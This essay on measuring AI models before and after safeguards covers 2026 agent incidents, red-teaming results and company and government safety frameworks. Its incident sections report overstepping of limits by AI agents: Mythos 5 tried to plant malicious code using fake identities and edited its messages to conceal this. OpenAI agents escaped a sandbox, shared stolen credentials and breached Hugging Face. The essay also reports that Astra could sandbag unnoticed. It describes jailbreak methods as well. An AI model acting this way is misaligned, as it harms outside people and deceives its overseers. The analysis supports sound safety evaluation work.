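In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases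 only human vigilance had prevented it.

Both design choices made the attack possible, but other causes contributed. The task was very hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible within the rules. The instructions did not forbid deceiving people or attacking outside systems, because AISI had not thought such a ban necessary for models with alignment training. AISI also reports that the agent sometimes behaved this way even when it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

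Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the attack with a program that imitated the internet, so the models' actions could not reach a real person. They started from the agent's own summary of its progress and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked separately, it often answered that attacking would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

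In the 100 simulated challenges based on the same incident, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer. The incident was therefore not a one-off, though the behavior was much more common in some models than in others.

In these experiments, AISI set out to learn how well the models could hack, and it found that some of them would hack strangers to finish a task. A test of capability can therefore also reveal propensity. Because the researchers switched the classifiers off throughout, the experiments do not show how much difference the classifiers would have made.

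### Were safeguards reduced in the Hugging Face incident?

Earlier the same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test with reduced safeguards. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes" and ran without the classifiers that normally block high-risk hacking. In its later technical report, OpenAI added that they also lacked two other protections used in its products: standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. The aim was to measure the models' "true capabilities".

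Unlike AISI, OpenAI had not given the agents direct internet access. They could install software only through an internal storage service called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet. Agents from separate runs left one another messages in the service's folders and shared stolen credentials. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

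The agents were looking for solutions to their test, a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. They were doing roughly the opposite of sandbagging. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them already had the right answer by cheating, but kept going because they had read that the grader would also check how they found it. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so anyone who took the scores at face value would have credited the models with attacks they never carried out as intended.

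The effort to elicit full ability made the incident more likely. OpenAI let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message exchange. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up about 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. An evaluator needs hard tasks and large reasoning budgets to find the limit of a model's ability, but these also give an agent a reason to look for a way around a task and the time to find one.

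OpenAI believes its product safeguards would have caught the behaviour. In preliminary experiments, restoring the usual instructions and the scaffolding of its Codex programming tool cut attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of their former rate. This suggests that evaluators need not remove every safeguard at once. They have to remove a classifier that blocks hacking, because it would block the test itself. But an instruction to leave other people's systems alone should do little to lower a model's scores on tasks it can solve legitimately, and evaluators can check by comparing scores with and without it.

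### Making the tests safer

Anthropic, like OpenAI and AISI, has had trouble with such tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, one of them in January 2026. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. These tests, too, ran without the usual cyber safeguards.

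AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after its own incident. By 1 October it was able to resume most of its evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had restricted internet access, begun to monitor runs in real time and reviewed its test design. It continued to switch off classifiers. For its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it did so in a setting where another AI model simulated every response from the outside world, so no attack could reach a real target.

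Simulation makes the test much safer but less realistic. In 89% of the runs that Järviniemi and colleagues studied, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated, and the model may behave differently when it treats the outside world as real. A simulated server's responses are also another model's predictions of how a server would respond, so they are weak evidence of whether a new kind of attack would work. To measure hacking ability, evaluators still need real software to attack, on a network that an agent cannot leave, which OpenAI thought it had in July.

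## Measuring a system with its safeguards on

The agents that attacked outsiders in July 2026 were running without some of their usual safeguards. Most people only use models with the usual safeguards on, and a post-mitigation evaluation tests models in that state.

### What evaluators measure

The simplest measurement is how often the system answers harmful requests. Evaluators write a set of requests, send them to the system, and have a person or another AI model judge whether each reply would help someone do harm. Anthropic's set covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

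A count of answers doesn't show how useful they are, so evaluators also measure how much ability gets through. They give the guarded system the same tasks as the unguarded model and compare the scores. The result depends on what the service does with a task it catches. Many services refuse, while Fable 5 hands the task to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Suppose the safeguards catch a share f of tasks at the start, the strong model scores m on the tasks it keeps, and the weaker model scores w on the tasks it receives. The guarded system then scores

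fw + (1 − f)m.

If the service refuses instead, w is zero.

Evaluators also ask experts to attack the safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. The experts may disguise a request, split a task into innocent-looking parts or automate thousands of attempts. They report how long they needed and how much they unlocked. A successful attack, or jailbreak, is universal if it gets the system to help with most or all tasks in a subject, and task-specific if it works on only one. Anthropic red-teamed Fable 5 with hacking tasks that two older models could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed one, the cause was probably its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

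A system that refused every request would get a perfect score on all these tests, so evaluators also send harmless requests on sensitive subjects and count the refusals. Safeguards that reduce harmful answers often increase these refusals. Anthropic tested Fable 5 through its API, the connection that programmers use, and on its chat site, which gives the model standing instructions. The model helped with fewer harmful requests on the chat site than through the API (1.5% compared with about 3.1%), but it refused more harmless ones (0.49% compared with 0.01%).

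### Why a good result is only a lower bound on harm

One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about hacking, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. AISI's red-teamers tested the same launch safeguards and, within a few hours, developed a jailbreak that got answers to requests of this kind. The partner's 0% compliance rate was accurate for the jailbreaks it tried, but a poor estimate of what an expert could do.

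A long run of failed attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a private contest, participants made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 and none succeeded. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of success, all 2,000 would fail about 14% of the time. At that rate, someone who could make 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, unless Anthropic noticed and closed the account first. Real attempts aren't independent, and a single attempt using a new idea can have a better chance of success than thousands of repetitions of an old one.

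Safeguards also change, so an older test result can overstate or understate what a system can do now. After a jailbreak led to the suspension of both models in June, Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, as Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026). The weights had not changed, but a test from early June would no longer have described the system.

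A result holds only for the form of access that the evaluators tested. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, the model helped with 5.3% of harmful requests through the API without standing instructions, and 0.5% on the chat site with them. Anthropic left its classifiers off in both tests, so neither figure describes the full product. Still, a company building its own service on the API shouldn't rely on the chat site's figure. Bowen and colleagues warn that if a service lets customers retrain a model, they may use the retraining to bring back unsafe behaviour.

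### An early comparison of both readings

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues compared capability and refusal in four leading models. They had no true pre-mitigation models, because companies keep those private, so they used the public models' accuracy on WMDP-Chem as a proxy for capability. WMDP-Chem is a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that could be relevant to weapons. Accuracy was a usable proxy because the questions are bland enough that the models almost never refused them.

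To measure refusal, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone planning harm might ask. They kept the 39 that the classifier Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. An automated grader then checked whether each model had complied.

The grid that Bowen and colleagues propose sorts models by whether they have a dangerous capability and whether they reliably refuse to use it. Where a model falls depends on the accuracy that the evaluator will accept:

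| Model | Accuracy | Compliance with harmful requests | If 60% accuracy is too high | If up to 80% is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Dangerous but refuses; may be safe as a restricted service with protected weights | Not dangerous, and refuses |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Dangerous and often complies; needs better safeguards before any deployment | Not dangerous, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model arrives |
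| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Not dangerous, and refuses; may be safe even with public weights | The same |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Not dangerous, and refuses; may be safe even with public weights | The same |

The verdict on o1 and GPT-4o depends on where the cut-off is set. GPT-4o's refusals look inadequate at either cut-off, but an evaluator who set it at 80% accuracy and tested only capability would have missed that. In a later summary in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) add a 20% cut-off for compliance and call both cut-offs arbitrary.

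The numbers are too rough to support decisions about real models. A model that complied with five of the 39 requests could have an underlying compliance rate from about 6% to 27%, a range that includes the 20% line. The suggestion that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might be safe with public weights is the weakest, because its 55% is a lower bound on its ability and better elicitation could easily raise it above 60%.

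The researchers used multiple-choice accuracy as a stand-in for capability and checked it on Llama 3, a family of models with public weights. They retrained five of these models on 55 harmful requests with detailed answers. In one model with 8 billion parameters, refusals of the 39 requests fell from 80% to 8%, while multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 54% to 52%. This supports using a public model's multiple-choice score to estimate its capability.

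The score may not show what an attacker would get. The best-scoring retrained Llama model answered 66% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but only 23% of the open-ended requests. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one. But the researchers trust the open-ended scores less because the automated grader was sometimes inconsistent.

Bowen and colleagues also answer several objections to reporting both readings, including that a developer needs only one good argument that a model is safe, either that it lacks the dangerous ability or that it reliably refuses. They reply that evaluations should also guide later work. Testing refusals on a harmless model shows whether the same methods might hold on a dangerous one, and testing the capability of a well-guarded model helps people prepare for the safeguards failing. This is a good reason to run both tests, but lack of ability is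 the stronger argument on its own, because a model that clearly can't help with a weapon stays harmless even if its refusals fail.

Another objection is that capability scores are only lower bounds. The researchers recommend that policymakers leave a safety margin, and they think this uncertainty strengthens the case for pre-mitigation tests, since people need to prepare for the worst case even if it is unlikely. A third objection is that someone might steal a helpful-only version made for testing. The researchers answer that developers can restrict access to it and secure it well. They concede that their approach is aimed at misuse by people and would reveal little about a model that was itself deceptive.

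### One model with two names

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 allow a more direct comparison because they have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. In Fable 5, a probe screens all traffic for hacking by reading the model's internal activity. A separate AI model examines whatever the probe flags and helps decide whether to block it.

Anthropic ran its hacking tests on Mythos 5 with these safeguards off. It did not publish hacking scores for Fable 5. The classifiers consistently triggered on the tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost identically to Opus 4.8:

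| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8, standing in for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks | 88.4% | 8.8% |
| Progress towards a full attack on known flaws in part of the Chrome browser | 78% | 40% |
| Finding a new flaw in open-source software and gaining at least some control over its memory | 32.4% | 18.2% |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |

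On the Chrome test, called ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, or 99.3%. The formula then gives 0.993 × 40 + 0.007 × 78, or about 40%, almost exactly Opus 4.8's score. That calculation assumes the safeguards catch each attempt at the start, but they took an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300. Fable 5 seems to have gained little from those early turns, since it made no progress in hacking tests that Anthropic ran with flagged requests blocked instead of passed on.

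None of these tests involved attempts to hide what the user was doing, so the guarded score is an estimate for people who don't try to get round the safeguards. If an attacker's disguise worked half the time, the same formula would give 59% on ExploitBench.

The table also shows that the safeguards reduce some abilities much more than others. Opus 4.8 could rarely attack Firefox, so passing that task to it removes most of the danger. But it was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, so a user of Fable 5 loses little on that task. A service that passes requests to a weaker model is only as safe as that model with its own safeguards.

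Mythos 5 isn't a helpful-only model either, because it is trained to refuse harmful requests. Even without the classifiers, it responded harmlessly to 97% of the harmful requests in Anthropic's general tests, about the same as Fable 5. Its refusals may have lowered some of its hacking scores, but they can't have lowered its 88% on the Firefox test by much.

Anthropic used only Mythos 5 to test how the model behaves as an agent, so that the effects of the safeguards would stay separate from the model's own responses. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, calls this a mistake because the public uses Fable 5 and ought to know how it behaves with its safeguards on. He is right if the question is whether the product is safe, but Anthropic's method is better for finding out what the model itself tends to do. Anthropic could have answered both questions by testing Fable 5 as well.

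### How well the safeguards held

Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but did not expect them to be unbreakable. It planned to respond quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak.

AISI came closest to seriously breaking the safeguards. After its jailbreak first worked on single requests, AISI spent about two more days extending it to agents, and sometimes got the model to complete several steps of a malicious task. It could not reliably get the model to finish a long task. These were interim results from a short period of testing, and AISI was still working on the attack when Anthropic released Fable 5.

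Anthropic also ran a public contest with cash rewards, in which people made about 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and two task-specific ones, both on simpler tasks. But the contestants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. They could not go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, and they could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks.

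An automated attacker that Anthropic built could do both. It completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks against Fable 5, compared with 57% against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their usual safeguards. This is the best evidence of improvement, because Anthropic ran the same attacker against all three models. Anthropic considers the 5% minor because some of the tasks were as simple as encrypting files on a remote server.

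Paid outside testers had mixed results. Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with safeguards much like Fable 5's, after five days of adapting an attack it had developed on an earlier version. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. The tests suggest that Fable 5's safeguards would stop most amateurs and slow down experts. They are much weaker evidence about a well-funded group with months to work, because nobody tested for that long.

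### How many harmless requests were caught

In early figures, fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a switch to Opus 4.8. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this includes requests the classifiers were right to catch, so the share of sessions wrongly interrupted must be lower. For people in some professions, though, the share could be far higher. If 40 in every 1,000 sessions concerned defensive security work, and the classifiers interrupted all of those and no others, they would interrupt only 4% of sessions overall but 100% of those on defensive security.

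This may explain why a security practitioner complained in SecurityBrief US that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more than 5% of the time. The practitioner had taken the 5% for a false-positive rate. Biologists had a similar problem. Anthropic knew that its biology classifier would catch many harmless questions, and accepted this because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. According to Anthropic, the classifier it added after the June jailbreak also caused more false alarms in routine coding.

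Anthropic's own test of harmless requests, in which Fable 5 refused almost nothing, doesn't measure this drawback well. The test probably didn't count a request as refused if Opus 4.8 answered it instead, even though the user got a weaker model than the one they chose.

For a different risk, Anthropic at first tried safeguards that users could not see. If someone seemed to be using Fable 5 to develop a rival leading model, the system would have given less effective help. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism, it reversed the decision within 48 hours and made the switch to Opus 4.8 visible, while warning that this would mean more false alarms. Attackers can see when they have triggered a visible safeguard, so it has to cover a wider range of requests. But hidden safeguards would have undermined outside evaluation, because testers could not have known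 whether a weak answer had been deliberately weakened.

### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

The gap between the two readings grew with version 5.1, released in September 2026. Mythos 5.1 built a working Firefox attack in 98% of trials, up from 88%, and reached an average of 12.6 of the 16 milestones on ExploitBench, up from 10.8. Fable 5.1 still passed flagged hacking requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic again concluded that Fable added nothing to what Opus 4.8 could do. An evaluator who looked only at the guarded system would have seen no change in hacking ability between the two versions.

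Anthropic also changed what the safeguards were meant to block. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. It interrupts defensive work less often than Fable 5 did at launch. The system may now be supposed to answer some requests that it was once right to block, so evaluators can't compare block rates across versions without checking what each version was meant to block.

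Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a complete working attack from it alone. In four sessions, however, the testers obtained one by combining its answers to separate, permitted requests with a weaker model's work. An evaluation of a single system can therefore miss harm that comes from using two together. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. Testing the weaker model alone on the same tasks would show whether that is true.

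Anthropic now judges a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how much human effort an attack still requires, and how easily an attacker could find it. This is more informative than counting successful jailbreaks, because one that works on a single simple task matters far less than one that works on every task. By September, Anthropic had found no jailbreak of Fable 5 or 5.1 that was critical by these criteria.

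Version 5.2 followed in November with the same arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one underlying model, which the public gets with strong safeguards. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos through Anthropic's verification programmes. Biology results for Mythos 5.2 suggest another rise in ability. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an exercise in which 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

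The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model's scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. This is the right choice for customers, who will use the guarded system, but it can understate what the model can do, even on harmless work. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because the hacking safeguards triggered on tasks unrelated to hacking.

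### Which decision each reading can inform

The Mythos reading describes a model that can turn known browser crashes into working attacks almost every time. It should guide decisions about who may use the model without the classifiers, how strongly to protect the weights from theft, and how much effort to put into the safeguards. It also rules out publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the classifiers.

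On the Fable reading, the same model gives ordinary users about as much help with hacking as Opus 4.8, which they could already use, and experts need hours or days of work to get more. This reading can help in deciding whether to offer the public service, whether a classifier is too broad or too narrow, and when a new jailbreak calls for a repair. It would be a poor guide to how well the weights should be guarded, because a security team that saw only the Firefox score of 8.8% would not know that the stolen model could reach 98%.

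## What company frameworks and laws count

Most large AI developers have published frameworks for rating their models and deciding when to release them, and several governments have written rules for the same models. Under nearly all of these frameworks and rules, safeguards don't count in judging whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability, but they do count in judging whether it can be released. Meta's framework and an early one from xAI are the main exceptions.

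### How OpenAI changed its method

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) had a scorecard with two columns, one for the model without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and one for the model with them (post-mitigation). OpenAI planned to run the same tests on both versions and give each a risk level of low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomous action. The pre-mitigation level determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation level was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that level was high or below.

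In one of the framework's examples, a newly trained model scores "high" on persuasion. OpenAI would immediately tighten security, add safeguards, and test again. If the version with safeguards scored "medium", OpenAI could release it. Fortune (2025) summarised the rule as a promise not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk". That is accurate only for risk after safeguards, since a model that scored "critical" without them could still qualify for release.

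Rerunning the same tests on the guarded model cannot measure every safeguard, however. OpenAI suggested that limiting a model to trusted users might be an effective mitigation, but this would not change a benchmark score, and neither would banning accounts after signs of misuse. Refusals do lower the score, but the size of the drop may be a poor guide to how the model would respond to a skilled attacker. OpenAI meant to allow for this by testing the "worst known case" of the guarded model too.

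OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the second score, and its change log calls the old approach "flawed". The thresholds, now called High and Critical, describe capability alone. Evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, with the strongest settings and the best available scaffolding. If the model reaches a threshold, OpenAI writes a separate report on the safeguards. Its Safety Advisory Group then judges how much risk would remain and advises leadership, which makes the decision.

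The safeguards report has to pair each way severe harm could happen with a measure against it. For misuse, OpenAI can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring would stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. Each argument needs its own evidence, which is a better way to assess safeguards than repeating a biology test. For monitoring, the evidence might be how quickly staff fix a known jailbreak, or how many accounts a tester can create without being detected.

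The 2025 rule is also looser. In 2023 the guarded model had to reach a named level before release. Since 2025 the safeguards have had to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that a framework with no stated level of assurance "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, although the old levels were also imprecise and OpenAI had described them as speculative.

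The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, find that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI's release decisions can therefore depend on a rival's safeguards as well as its own.

OpenAI's framework has a less obvious gap in how it treats training data. It lists data filtering and unlearning among its safeguards, but refusals are the only safeguard its instructions for threshold tests mention removing. If OpenAI filtered virology out of a model's training data, evaluators could follow those instructions and still rate the model without that knowledge. The framework suggests retraining the model when OpenAI plans to publish its weights. Skipping this step makes sense for a model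 that people use only through a guarded service, because they cannot retrain it, but a thief who stole the weights could.

### A model above the top threshold

OpenAI first applied the Critical level in 2026. Under the 2025 framework, it was supposed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company determined on 7 August that its new model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and was still holding back its largest planned training run.

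On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI used different evidence for the rating and the release decision. The benchmark results it published for the rating came from a version of Astra with access to advanced security features that ordinary users do not get. That version scored 100% on ExploitBench, the Chrome test. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI also built a test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Working with experts, it also built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer.

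For the release decision, OpenAI looked at what users and the model itself could do with protections in place. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added classifiers, stricter refusals for accounts it considered risky, and monitoring that can stop the model mid-task. At first, only a small group of testers got access for advanced security work.

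None of these measures changed the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model, still describes Astra as Critical. The 2023 rules would have required OpenAI to show that the version with safeguards scored no higher than "medium", but the 2025 rules allowed it to release a product while stating that the underlying model can break into many well-protected systems without human guidance.

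It is less clear that OpenAI kept to its rule about halting development. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. OpenAI could argue that the new security requirements were the standard the framework called for. But the September post describes what the safeguards must achieve only in general terms and gives no specific threshold, so an outsider cannot check whether OpenAI met the condition for resuming.

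The *Safety overview* also reports that Astra, when told to, could sandbag without the monitors noticing. This hardly matters for hacking, where Astra already has the highest rating, but it matters more in any subject where a model scores just below a threshold. Under the 2025 framework, evaluators should either overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true ability.

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had begun. The September release still used the 2025 thresholds.

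### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's original policy tied each level of capability to a set of required protections, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Evaluators were meant to test models without safety training that might hide an ability. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they were above it but the stronger ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further assessment confirmed that these safeguards were sufficient. Safeguards affected whether Anthropic could release a model, but not whether the model had crossed the threshold.

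According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the result might be less safe. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

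Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has separate parts for recommendations to the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety work, and regular risk reports with provisions for outside review. A risk report covers what the models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place, and then assesses the overall risk. Ability and safeguards are still separate subjects. The main change is that a finding of dangerous ability used to trigger a fixed set of protections and is now one part of a broader argument about risk. Outside reviewers can criticise that argument, but it is harder to predict what would make Anthropic stop.

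Google DeepMind separates the two readings most clearly. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, has one step for "inherent" risk and, after mitigation, another for "residual" risk. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable only after both steps. It has defined its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", so a model can reach one even if its safeguards are strong.

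*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, welcomed a new set of tracked capability levels and a higher security standard, but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This is a bigger problem for the decision about residual risk than for capability testing, because outside evaluators with access to a model without safeguards can repeat a capability test but not a company's judgement about what risk is acceptable.

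Another critical post, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, argued that companies were paying attention to the wrong safeguards. Its author expected protections against misuse through a service to improve somewhat, but thought that models acting against their developers' intentions and theft of the weights were much larger problems. Anthropic was the only company that said it wanted to protect its weights against governments, and the author did not find that credible without a more detailed plan. If the author is right, a company can correctly rate a model without counting safeguards and still respond badly to the rating, by adding filters that would not apply to a stolen copy.

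### Thresholds that safeguards can change

Meta also defines its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. But under the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the measures for critical risk, the highest level, apply if a model has reached the critical threshold "and cannot be mitigated". On the natural reading of that phrase, those measures would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon if Meta's filters reliably prevented it from doing so. The filters would take the model out of the critical category, as glasses took the sisters in *Sutton* out of the category of disabled people.

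The previous version of this sentence committed Meta to "stop development" and take the listed measures. The new version includes only the measures. Both versions include the condition about mitigation, so Meta has always let safeguards affect whether its strictest rules apply.

This approach can work for a model that stays on Meta's computers, as long as nobody steals it. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) concluded that safeguards had reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", the company's assistant. That conclusion would not apply if Meta published the model's weights, as it did with its earlier Llama models, so Meta would need to assess the risk again for each form of release.

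xAI went furthest in relying on safeguards. The framework that xAI (2025) published in August 2025 covered malicious use and loss of control. To release a system, xAI had to keep its answer rate below 1 in 20 on "restricted queries", meaning requests that the model was supposed to refuse. For loss of control, the model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Both criteria measure how a system tends to behave, and neither measures what it can do.

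A refusal rate can make the less dangerous of two models look more dangerous. A model that knows nothing about pathogens but answers every question would fail xAI's test, while one that could design a pathogen but refused 96 requests in 100 would pass. xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 requests is also not very reassuring when users can reword a refused request and try again. The rate also depends on how hard the testers try to get past refusals. Astra answered 8.5% of the jailbreak requests in OpenAI's test, but those were deliberate attacks, so the figure doesn't show that Astra would exceed xAI's limit on ordinary harmful questions.

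*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the framework's thresholds "near-meaningless" because meeting them provides little evidence of safety. It also said that xAI had not disclosed whether its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, met the limit on restricted queries. xAI did argue that the model's honesty results raised no serious concern, because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. The post replied that the framework made no exception for coding models. About a week later, the post's author reported that xAI had not responded.

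In the framework it published on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) sorts what it tests into three groups: potential for abuse, such as weakness to jailbreaks; worrying propensities, such as deceiving users; and dual-use capabilities, such as hacking. This is an improvement because xAI can now record that a model is good at hacking even if the model refuses to hack.

### What governments count

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government about "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large, general models that excelled, or could easily be modified to excel, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, such as making it much easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. The definition covered models "even if they are provided to end users with technical safeguards" intended to block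 the dangerous abilities.

That clause closely resembles the 2008 Act's instruction to disregard the benefits of mitigating measures. Like mitigating measures under the Act, safeguards became relevant after coverage was decided. A company with a covered model had to report its red-team test results and describe what it had done to improve those results. The order did not ban the release of any model, so covering too many models would mostly have meant extra paperwork.

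The clause had little practical effect because the reporting duty initially depended on how much computing a company had used in training, with a main threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That threshold did not account for a model's safeguards or its abilities. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the government had replaced the threshold with a test of what models could do.

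California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, went further. Its first version defined a "hazardous capability" as one that could enable harms such as mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The definition included abilities that would appear only after outside experts trained the model further to demonstrate them. To escape most of the bill's duties, a developer had to rule out any hazardous capability, with a safety margin for later modification.

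Developers of open models objected that they could not know what strangers would add to a model after downloading it. The objection is partly valid, because enough further training can make almost any model dangerous. Later versions of the bill replaced the term "hazardous capability" with a test of whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Under those versions, anyone who spent more than $10 million on further training would become responsible for the result. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

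The European Union's AI Act also starts with a computing threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever safeguards the provider adds. The Code of Practice describes how providers can meet their duties under the Act. Its second draft, from December 2024, called for estimates of risk both with and without mitigations, much like OpenAI's original scorecard.

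Under the final Code, from July 2025, providers instead normally define risk tiers by what a model can do, although they may add its propensities or estimates of risk. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed an ability or someone gets round the safeguards. OpenAI made a similar change between 2023 and 2025. The final Code gives providers more room to choose suitable evidence, but the draft would have made it easier for a regulator to see how much of a safety claim depended on the safeguards.

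California's Senate Bill 53, a narrower law passed in 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they decide whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", how they apply mitigations, and how they review both before deployment or extensive internal use. This order suggests that developers should assess capabilities first. But the law does not require them to remove refusals before testing, so a company could probably comply by publishing and following a framework with a threshold based on refusals.

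New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It would have barred developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have used safeguards to meet that test, since it concerned the effects of deployment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

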